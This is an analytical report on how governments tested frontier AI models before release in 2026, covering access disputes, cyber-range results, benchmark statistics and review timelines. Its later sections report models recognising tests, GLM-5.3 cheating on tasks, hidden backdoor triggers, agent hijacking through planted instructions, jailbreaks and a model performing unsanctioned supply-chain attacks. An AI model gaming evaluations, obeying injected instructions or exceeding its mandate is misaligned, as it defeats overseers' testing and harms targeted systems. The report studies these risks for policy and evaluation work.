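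On 24 September, Politico revealed the request by the Office of the National Cyber Director. It cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Two days earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Kelly understood the request to cover these models. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg on 25 September, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model, as Stan reported.

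Britain had no contract or law to rely on, so it lobbied. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request, and partly credited Narayan, the AI minister. Narayan credited a recent AI summit with King Charles, attended by ministers and technology executives. Neither the White House nor the two companies had commented when Reuters covered the story, so the American reasons are unknown. Reuters, in a report printed by the Straits Times, saw the change as a sign of a softer stance on international safety work.

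### British access since October

The institute's access since then looks much as it did before the dispute. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed review of their system card, includes a section on testing by the UK AISI among the alignment results, so the institute almost certainly received the model before launch. The card for Mythos 5.1 has no such section in its contents, though it credits METR and several private companies.

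The evidence about OpenAI's models is less clear. On 1 December the institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers tests on a simulated company network with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. That is deeper access than any customer gets. But OpenAI had already released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and the summary doesn't give the date the institute received it. SecureBio had the model three weeks before launch, so OpenAI was sharing it with outsiders by then.

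The public doesn't know whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. The answer matters less for safety now that Mythos 5.2 is out, but it would show whether the reversal also covered the model that the dispute was originally about.

### Who should test first

The American argument is that a model unusually good at finding flaws could find them in American government systems, so the administration wanted to repair those systems before sharing the model with partners. Every additional group of testers also adds accounts that someone could misuse and staff whom a foreign spy could target. The July incident lends this some support, because a friendly government's test had effects outside the test. But American testers could have the same accident, so the incident supports strict containment more than it supports deciding the order of access by nationality.

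Britain has the same defensive interest. Its hospitals and ministries use much of the same software as American ones, so a flaw that British testers find could be repaired in both countries. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that when Narayan announced the restored access, he mentioned two pilot projects in which frontier AI had found more than 1,000 possible weak spots. Narayan also set up a task force to protect government systems from AI-driven attacks. Having to wait for access would set back Britain's defensive work.

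The request also put a second government's tests at risk. Bloomberg describes the UK AISI as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. The executive order covers only hacking, and the American centre concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks, while the British institute's contributions to recent system cards include alignment and monitorability. If the British tests stopped, no American agency would clearly be responsible for replacing them. Where both countries test for the same danger, a second team can catch the first team's mistakes, which matters a lot when the American benchmark is classified.

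Testing first in the United States and then in Britain would work only if there were enough time, and there may not be. If the imaginary company planned to give its model to trusted partners on 1 May and to the public on 15 May, and American agencies used their full 30 days, British testers would have two weeks at most before the public release. They would also start on the day that banks and utilities got the model, too late to protect those first users. Testing in parallel avoids this. The two governments' joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 shows that they can do it, at least when neither regards the model as a threat to its own networks. A short American head start with a fixed end date would be a reasonable compromise, and would address the one specific worry the White House raised.

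### The developer's home government

Before September 2026, critics of voluntary access usually objected that a company could withdraw it. The dispute showed that the US government could also get access withdrawn. Britain had a memorandum with OpenAI and had cooperated with Anthropic for years, and neither company had publicly complained about the institute's work, but the US government's request took priority.

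Asked whether the new arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". But he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models.

A legal right to access would help only in part. Anthropic supplies its models in the European Economic Area through an Irish subsidiary, which the Commission can question and fine. But if the Commission demanded a version of Mythos without safeguards and the US government forbade Anthropic to export it, Anthropic would have to break either EU or US rules. It might withdraw the model from the European market to avoid that choice, and the Commission would then have enforced its law without being able to test the model.

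The American centre has never had this problem with the five companies that signed its agreements, because they are all American. It does have the problem with Chinese developers, whose models it tests only after the weights are online.

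## What is tested and what the tests have found

Testers have a few weeks with the company's model to find out what someone could do with it. They ask it questions, run it on simulated computer networks, compare people who use it with people who don't, have specialists probe it, and try to get past its safeguards. Most of the results that governments have published concern hacking, and these changed quickly in 2026. In April, an AI model took over a simulated company network from start to finish for the first time in a British test. By late July, four closed models on general release had done the same, as had a Chinese model whose developer was about to publish the weights.

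### Five ways to test a model

The cheapest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that a computer can mark. GPQA Diamond, a widely used science benchmark, keeps only multiple-choice questions that experts got right and most non-experts got wrong. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), all five models scored between 90% and 96% on it, so it no longer distinguishes a frontier model from one several months behind. A benchmark score also measures performance only on the questions in the set. NIST's statistical guidance separates this "benchmark accuracy" from "generalized accuracy", an estimate of how the model would do on similar questions, according to ExecutiveGov. That estimate is very uncertain when the set has 30 questions.

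Testers mostly use agent tasks to measure hacking ability. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line, that works through many steps without human help. In a capture-the-flag task, the agent must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a set of 70 narrow hacking tasks, sorted by the experience a human would need. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, and eight require more than ten years in the field.

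A cyber range is a simulated network. The UK AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines, and an attacker needs 32 steps to get from initial access to full control. The institute estimates that a human expert would take about 20 hours to complete them.

In an uplift study, researchers give some people the model and others only ordinary tools, then set everyone the same task. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results.

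Specialists also question models without a fixed script. A virologist may notice that a fluent answer omits the crucial step, which an automated grader would probably miss. But nobody can repeat the conversation exactly with the next model, so this method is better for finding problems than for tracking progress.

Safeguard tests measure how often the product gives help it should refuse. For its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI left the American models' filters on during these tests and switched them off when it measured capability.

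### The joint tests of 2024

The American and British institutes published their first joint results in November 2024, on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. The institutes' December report on OpenAI's o1 did not cover safeguards.

The American team gave both models 40 public hacking challenges. Claude solved 32.5% of them and o1 solved 45%. The best older model in each report's comparison solved 35%, so Claude was about level with models already available and o1 was somewhat ahead. Both teams also routinely got past the version of Claude's safeguards they were given.

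Later reports followed these in including several kinds of test and a comparison with models already on the market. The comparison helps readers who don't know the 40 challenges interpret the 45% score. If a model already on sale scores the same, releasing the new one probably adds little danger.

### The Mythos series on British ranges

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that the model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level cyber tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

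Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones. The table shows how several models did on it, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Model | Results published | Average progress (of 32 steps) | Full takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 |
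| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3 (weights due days later) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading US models compared with Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 28.5 | Up to 7 of 10 |

The rise from three successes to six could be luck, because ten attempts is a small sample. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 45%, about a quarter of such tests would produce three or fewer successes, and about a quarter would produce six or more.

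The newer version's result on a different range, "Cooling Tower", makes it more likely that the improvement is real. This range simulates a site with operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the institute warned that its failure didn't show it was bad at attacking industrial systems. Within about a month, the newer version finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, as Shah reported.

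In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened this to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. At the first rate, ability would grow almost threefold in a year, and at the second almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster estimate, but two models are too few to show whether the trend has changed or jumped once.

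Some sceptics thought that Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes their argument that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet its launch caused much less alarm. CAISI's figures support them only in part. On a set of capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%, a gap small enough to be chance. On ExploitBench, where a model gets a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine and has to build an attack from it, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 40.7%, a gap far too big to be chance. Building an attack from a flaw is closer to what worries a government than solving capture-the-flag puzzles.

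The later Mythos 5 improved only modestly on hacking benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

### From a score to a judgement of risk

Suppose the imaginary company's model takes over The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and a health minister wants to know whether it could do the same to a hospital.

The range is easier to attack than a well-run hospital's network. The attacker starts inside, nobody is defending the range, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. The builders also put in a path that leads to full control, which a real network may not have. The UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, if someone told it to and gave it a way in. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences.

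The minister then needs to know how many hospitals are as badly defended as the range, who will be able to use the model, whether its safeguards will stop them, and whether they could do the same with a model they already have. No test of the model provides these facts. Two officials could agree on every score and still disagree about the danger because they answer these questions differently.

The institute plans to make the ranges harder by adding monitoring and defenders who respond during the attack. This would make the test more like an attack on a real hospital. It would also keep the test useful, since a range that every leading model finishes doesn't distinguish between them.

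### Attempts, budgets and tools

The range makes hacking look too easy in some respects, but the testers' own limits can make a model look too weak.

The number of tokens a tester allows affects results most. Models use tokens to reason and call tools, and they usually get further with more of them. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so the institute expects that it would do better with a higher limit. In its DeepSeek V4 tests, CAISI allowed about 1 million tokens, weighted by type, for each capture-the-flag task. Results from different institutes are therefore hard to compare, even when the tasks look similar.

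The number of attempts works in much the same way. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and an 88% chance in twenty, and an attacker needs only one success. But real defenders may notice the failed attempts, and tests on a cyber range don't account for that.

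The UK AISI estimated that a full run on the cyber range costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at developers' advertised prices. Twenty runs with GLM-5.2 would therefore cost less than $1,000. But more runs won't help if a model always gets stuck at the same step, and the institute could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

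The wording of a prompt can change a score. When CAISI left out the answer format that Z.ai recommends, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower in mathematics. The UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from open models and said that it had probably underestimated them slightly. A criminal who specialised in one model might get better results from it than the government's testers did.

A high score shows that a model can do a task under test conditions, but a low score may only mean that the testers didn't find out how to get the model to do it. In early 2026, NIST introduced draft guidance on running such tests in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, acknowledging that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

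### American tests of Chinese models

Most of the American centre's detailed reports since 2025 are about Chinese models, which anyone can download. The AI Action Plan requires the centre to assess them.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent obeys them instead of its user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow such instructions. In these simulated tests, hijacked agents sent out login details and ran malware.

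Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking from Moonshot and found it only modestly better than DeepSeek's model. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI found a gap of about eight months.

To get that figure, CAISI combined 16 benchmarks in five fields, using a method from school exams called item response theory. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

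pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. It then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving. CAISI got the "eight months" figure by finding an earlier American model with about the same ability as DeepSeek V4, which was GPT-5.

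A single overall score would hide how much a model's results vary from one kind of test to another. DeepSeek V4 scored 96% or 97% on the mathematics tests, close to GPT-5.5, but an estimated 32% on the hacking challenges, where GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

CAISI says it fixed its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, which should ease any suspicion that an American agency chose tests to favour American companies. Two of the benchmarks were not public, so a developer could not easily have trained its model on the answers. When the 2025 report came out, the commerce secretary announced that "American AI dominates", but CAISI has also published results that favour China. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but in 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

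The best check on CAISI's findings is the UK AISI's testing of GLM-5.2. CAISI found the model about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released about four months earlier. The UK AISI found the same on its own narrow tasks, but on its cyber ranges GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. Because the two governments used different tests and got similar results, it is unlikely that either result came from picking favourable tests.

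The two institutes then worked together on Kimi K3. Moonshot had launched the model as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, so this time the governments reported on a Chinese model before its weights were due to be released. The institutes could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

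Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's own report had given GLM-5.2 about 21%, so small differences between reports mean little. The worst outcome in the benchmark is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading models averaged 20. The overall score does not show this difference, which is probably the most important result in the report for a defender.

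### What safeguard tests found

CAISI's 2025 tests found that when researchers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

GLM-5.2 did better. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a public jailbreak, and none of the 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on it. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building attacks but weren't described as malicious, it never refused. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work either.

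One difficulty is that a security engineer and a criminal may make the same request. A model that refused every request to test a flaw would be useless to the engineer. Users can also remove an open model's refusals, so these tests show only the minimum that a determined person could obtain from it.

GLM-5.2 also answered more of the sensitive biological questions than American models did, and in more detail. CAISI's test did not check whether the answers were correct. A detailed wrong answer counts against the safeguards but might not help anyone make a weapon. Finding out whether the answers would help takes a different kind of study.

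### Uplift and the draft of November 2026

In biology, governments care about whether a model makes people more dangerous, and uplift studies come closest to testing this. The British finding that AI helped non-experts with lab work came from this kind of study. But uplift studies are slow and need many people.

Suppose researchers give 100 biology students a harmless lab task that resembles a step in making a pathogen. Fifty can use the imaginary company's model, and fifty have only the internet. Thirteen students in the first group succeed (26%), compared with six in the second (12%). The first group's success rate is about twice as high, but with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to +29 percentage points. The result is consistent with the model making no difference or adding almost 30 points, so the researchers would need several hundred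 students to be reasonably sure whether it helps.

The result also depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. If it can use last year's models, the study measures how much the new model adds to the danger. If it has only a search engine, the study measures the effect of AI as a whole, and the uplift will probably look larger. Students may also be a poor stand-in for a group with money and a year to work. The lab work alone could take longer than the whole pre-release review, so reviewers often fall back on question sets and expert probing.

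On 24 November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced CAISSI's draft guide to uplift studies, SP 2400-801. The public can comment until 22 February 2027. The guide is voluntary, like the centre's other guidance. Common methods would be particularly useful for these studies, because a company that designs its own can make uplift look smaller by choosing a strong comparison group or a task that is too hard for everyone.

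### The international network's joint tests

The network of institutes has mostly evaluated testing methods. In a trial run in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method affected the results.

Singapore led a larger exercise, published in 2025, to test whether safeguards work in languages other than English. Institutes tested two open models with more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages, including Japanese, Korean, French, Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili, and native speakers checked the answers. Safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English. The human checks mattered because the AI model used to mark the answers made mistakes, for example when an answer opened with a refusal and then gave the information anyway.

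A third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the part on data leaks and fraud, and Britain led the part on hacking. The main purpose of the exercise was to learn how to run such tests, and it did not rank models. The network has since published a list of key practices and open questions on measurement, which NIST includes among the American centre's publications.

Japan has started to publish its own tests. On 30 October 2026 its institute reported that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's newer open model, was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The American centre also assessed GLM-5.3. Because the weights were public, any other member of the network with enough computing power could do the same.

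### Which dangers get tested

The American executive order covers only hacking. The Commerce Department's centre, CAISI, also works on biology, chemistry and the security of AI agents, and it tests the political answers of Chinese models. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese and with 7% in English. China's regulator also tests political answers, but it counts agreement with the party in a model's favour, whereas CAISI counts it against the model.

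Britain adds the risk that people lose control of AI systems. It also studies effects on society, such as AI's power to persuade and people's emotional reliance on chatbots. These effects build up over many conversations, so a test in the weeks before launch is unlikely to reveal them.

Under the EU's longer list of risks, a company must also consider whether its model could manipulate voters, though no standard test can determine this. Hacking gets the most attention partly because the tests for it are good. Testers can see whether an agent has taken over a network, and they can use a simulated network so that nobody is harmed.

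### When a model recognises the test

Some models can detect that they are being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that this ability was almost absent from Chinese models until early 2026, but that within a few months they had nearly caught up with American ones. In one case, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

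A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested affects some tests more than others. If a model takes over a simulated network, it has the ability to do so, whether or not it recognised the test. Recognition would distort the result only if the model failed on purpose. It is much more likely to distort tests of how a model tends to behave. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests 99% of the time when it recognises a test and 80% of the time otherwise. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the testers will measure a refusal rate of about 97%, and running more of the same tests won't bring their estimate closer to 80%.

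Tests can also overstate how badly a model would behave in real use. Mythos 5 may have behaved worse because it often decided, on poor grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated.

Testers can read a model's reasoning and count how often it mentions being tested. This works only as long as models write such thoughts down, and it would miss a model that recognised a test without doing so. Testers can also run more and less realistic versions of the same scenario and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Researchers with access to the weights can try to suppress the model's internal signs of recognising a test, then repeat the test. None of these methods is reliable yet.

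Models can also cheat on tests. The private evaluator Irregular found that GLM-5.3 reached some correct answers by breaking the rules of the task (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). A tester who sees only the final answer would overestimate the model's skill and miss that it ignores instructions. Testers therefore have to read the records of what the model did, which takes far longer than adding up scores.

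The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a report with another House committee, warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". The committees argue for removing these models from sensitive systems, so they have a reason to stress what tests can miss. But the point is sound for models from any country. If a developer trained a model to misbehave only in response to a particular phrase, a tester who never typed that phrase would miss the misbehavior.

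Making tests more realistic is the obvious way to keep models from recognising them, but it adds risk. The UK AISI gave its agents real internet access, and one of them targeted a real project. A fully sealed test is safer but easier for the model to recognise. In the autumn of 2026, CAISI published key practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation, according to NIST's list of publications.

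## How long review takes

Accounts of American AI review in 2026 include periods of 17, 30, 60, 90 and 120 days. These periods measure different things, such as the gap in British testers' access and the Super Intelligence Force's deadline, and none of them is the time a customer waits for a new model.

To compare countries, it helps to separate four durations:

- testing time, from the day testers get a model to the day they have findings;
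- release delay, the extra time the public waits because of the review;
- follow-up time, which a regulator takes to act once a model is out;
- set-up time, which a government needs to build the system in the first place.

Even long government testing may not delay a release if it happens during the weeks a company usually spends adjusting a model and its filters after training. Before the limited launch of GPT-5.6 in June, OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in its own safeguards.

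### Building the system

The American executive order gave agencies 60 days to write the classified benchmark and the framework. The Commerce Department's centre reached its first agreements about nine months after it was announced, and its first joint results with Britain came three months later. Britain was testing unreleased models less than a year after it set up a taskforce.

The European Union moved most slowly, with a year between the start of its duties for general-purpose models and the power to enforce them. China's rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, and Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the public 16 days later, on 31 August. Baidu had been running the chatbot for invited users since March, so the 16-day gap doesn't show how long review took.

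### What the 30 days cover

The White House order gives the government up to 30 days before a covered model goes to other trusted partners. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) that this isn't the same as 30 days before public release.

The order does not specify how long the trusted partners then have the model to themselves, when the agencies must report their findings, or what happens if a review is unfinished on day 30. The 30-day limit applies only to the government's head start over the partners, so the order does not cap how long the public waits. Under the order, a company could give the agencies the model for ten days and then keep it with partners for three months, or give the agencies all 30 days and release it to everyone the day after the partners got it.

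*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a note by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, advises developers to consider allowing for up to 30 days of government access in their release timelines, and customers to prepare for possible delays. This is sensible advice, but a customer who adds only 30 days to the expected launch date leaves out the partner phase.

### The American cases of 2026

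The table gives the release dates of the main American models from June to November 2026. There is no public date for the start of US government access to any of them.

| Model | Limited release | General release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 to approved organisations, 26 June | Fable 5 about 10 June; suspended 12 June; restored 1 July |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | 9 July |
| Claude Opus 5 | None reported | July |
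| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations, start of September | Fable 5.1, start of September |
| GPT-6 Astra | Businesses, 3 September | Phased; no clear date |
| Claude Opus 5.5; GPT-6 Sol and Luna | None reported | 22 September |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Cybersecurity partners, 30 September | Later; probably from mid-October |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | None reported | 9 November |
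| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | None reported | 17 November |

GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of a delay. OpenAI showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities and, at the government's request, launched on 26 June only for a small group of partners. It promised general release "in the coming weeks". *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The review ran through CAISI, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026). The limited phase lasted 13 days, until the public release on 9 July.

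Those 13 days are how long the release was delayed. How long CAISI spent testing is unknown, because nobody has published the date it first had the model. A full 30-day period before the limited launch would have started on 27 May, before Trump signed the order, and the framework didn't exist until August. GPT-5.6 is therefore weak evidence of how long a review under the framework takes.

Anthropic's Fable 5 shows how long follow-up can take after a release. The model first appeared about three weeks before 1 July (Schenck, *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*, 2026). On 12 June, within days of the launch, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to cut off access over export control concerns (The News International, *Fable 5 returns*, 2026). On 26 June the administration approved a limited release of the company's strongest cybersecurity model (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic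 limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after users had gone 19 days without it, following what Ticong calls a cyber review (*White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*, 2026). The order's 30-day limit did not apply, because it covers only access before a release.

GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI flagship released after the agencies finished the framework. OpenAI paused the model about a month before release (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*) and began a phased release on 3 September, initially limited to businesses (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). Officials took companies through the final framework on 4 August, 30 days before the release began, so the agencies could have completed a full 30-day review only if they started that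 day. The pause may have allowed time for the review, though OpenAI paused the model for its own safety reasons.

Gemini 4 Argon is the best documented use of the voluntary process, but even its record lacks the most important date. On 30 September, Google said that it was taking part in the process and giving the model only to cybersecurity partners, and that paying subscribers would get it next, after more testing (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Google published its safety account, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), on 13 October, which suggests a wider release at about that time. If so, the partner phase lasted about two weeks, similar to GPT-5.6's.

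GPT-6.2 Astra had no visible partner phase. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI released it in its chat product, coding tool and developer service on the same day. Outsiders had still tested it, since SecureBio had access three weeks before launch. This is a counterexample to the idea that every extra week of testing delays users' access by a week. It doesn't show how long the government had the model, or whether OpenAI would have launched sooner without a review.

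### How long British testers get

There seems to be no public figure for how many days the UK AISI had any of these models before release, but its reports and the companies' system cards allow some estimates.

Counting testing time up to the publication date overestimates it, because writing and checking a public report can take weeks after the tests are finished. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, and its alignment findings were in OpenAI's system card on launch day. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) came out on 28 September, 25 days after the launch. The report on the hacking skills of GPT-6.2 Astra came out 14 days after that model's release.

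If the institute got no version of Fable 5.2 during the dispute over access, it had at most about 29 days to review the model, from the news of the American reversal to the release.

The fastest documented review is the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, published a week after Moonshot made the model available as a service. It was a preliminary report on a few hacking tests.

The institute can't make a company wait for its findings, so the release delay is whatever the company decides to accept.

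### The European deadlines

The two European deadlines before release apply to the company, not the AI Office. The company has two weeks to submit the notification and until launch day to submit the model report. The office doesn't have to approve either document, so the company doesn't legally have to wait for it before releasing the model. If the company uses the 15 extra business days allowed for the full report, the office gets it about three weeks after launch.

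After a model's release, the deadlines fall almost entirely on companies rather than officials. The code gives a company two days to make a first report if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and 10 to 15 days for deaths and other serious harm. The AI Act sets no deadline for the Commission to finish an evaluation, and there is little precedent yet to show how long one might take.

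A company that disagrees with a decision to classify its model as a systemic risk also has to wait six months before it can ask the Commission to reconsider, and it may well have replaced the model by then. The request must give new reasons.

### Filing in China

China is the only country in this comparison whose rules routinely delay public release. Its older rules on algorithms give the regulator 30 working days, about six weeks, to register an algorithm once the paperwork is complete. The separate filing for generative AI has no published time limit.

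An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed its first review for reasons that weren't very clear, and that the whole process took months. Ernie Bot opened to the public in 2023, 168 days after its launch for invited users, though the rules were still being written for most of that time. These are only two cases, and neither is recent. Approval may be quicker now that companies know what the regulator expects, or for a company that has filed before.

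For South Korea and the countries with smaller institutes, there are no review times to report.

### One model, day by day

This example assumes that the imaginary company's model is ready for outside testing on 1 April (day 0), and that the company has finished its own tests and reports. Each government team needs 21 days to produce findings, except the American security agencies, which use their full 30. The company needs seven days to fix what a team finds. Trusted partners get the model 14 days before the public, close to the 13 days for GPT-5.6. The example also assumes that the filing in China takes four months.

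| System | What happens | Earliest public release |
|---|---|---|
| United States, company declines review | No legal wait | Day 0 |
| United States, full review | Agencies test on days 0–30; partners have the model on days 30–44 | Day 44 |
| United States, agencies need only 10 days | Partners have the model on days 10–24 | Day 24 |
| United Kingdom, testing alongside the United States | British findings on day 21; fixes by day 28 | Day 44, with no added delay |
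| United Kingdom, testing only afterwards | British testing on days 30–51; fixes by day 58 | Day 58 |
| European Union | Notification months earlier; report at launch | Day 0 |
| South Korea | Report to the ministry, not tied to the launch | Day 0 |
| China, chatbot for the Chinese public | Filing completed before opening | About day 120 |

If the British testers start on day 0, the company can act on their findings before the banks and utilities among its trusted partners get the model on day 30. If they start on day 30, the company has to postpone the launch by two weeks, from day 44 to day 58, or cut the tests short. Launching on day 44 with a week reserved for fixes would leave the testers seven days instead of 21.

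The results depend on the assumptions. If the American review took ten days, British testers who started afterwards would finish on day 31 and the company would have its fixes by day 38, still earlier than the public launch after a full American review. Reviewing in sequence is tolerable if the first review is short, but it works badly when that review can take a month and the company has already set a launch date.

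A company that launches worldwide on a single day will usually wait for the slowest review it has agreed to. In this example, it would wait until day 44, when the European report is also due. If the company used the extra time for the full version of the report, the AI Office would get it around day 65.

### Reviews and the pace of releases

OpenAI's recent flagships came out 56 and 75 days apart. GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July, GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. In between, the company pulled the release of GPT-6.1 (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). Anthropic's gaps were similar, at about 12 weeks between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and about ten between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Google, by contrast, released Gemini 4 nearly a year after Gemini 3, and a model that its chief executive had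 promised for June never appeared.

A 30-day review would take 40% to 54% of the time between two OpenAI flagship releases. This is workable, particularly if the review overlaps with the company's own testing. A four-month filing like China's would last longer than the whole gap, and a six-month European evaluation could end after two newer models had come out. Its findings might still apply to those models, since companies tend to reuse safeguards, but the Commission would need to confirm that.

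The releases also come close together. If the agencies had asked for the full 30 days with each model released in September 2026, they would have had five reviews open on 31 August: Anthropic's 5.1 models, GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5, the smaller GPT-6 models, and Gemini 4. Probably not all of these passed the classified threshold, but an agency that could comfortably handle one review at a time would still have had to rush some, start late, or ask companies to wait.

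### Speed against thoroughness

Some tests fit easily into 30 days. Testers can run many attempts at a cyber range at the same time, and they can build the range before the model arrives. The AI Security Institute used the same new range, Zero Energy, for GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Reusing a range shortens testing of each later model, although someone still has to read what the model did.

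Uplift studies take longer. In the earlier example of biology students, 26% of those with the model and 12% of those without it succeeded at a lab task. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, researchers need about 120 people in each group. If a laboratory can supervise 40 people a week, the study takes six weeks, not counting analysis. That is too long for a 21-day or 30-day limit, so a review that finds no danger within 30 days is weaker evidence about biological risks than about hacking risks.

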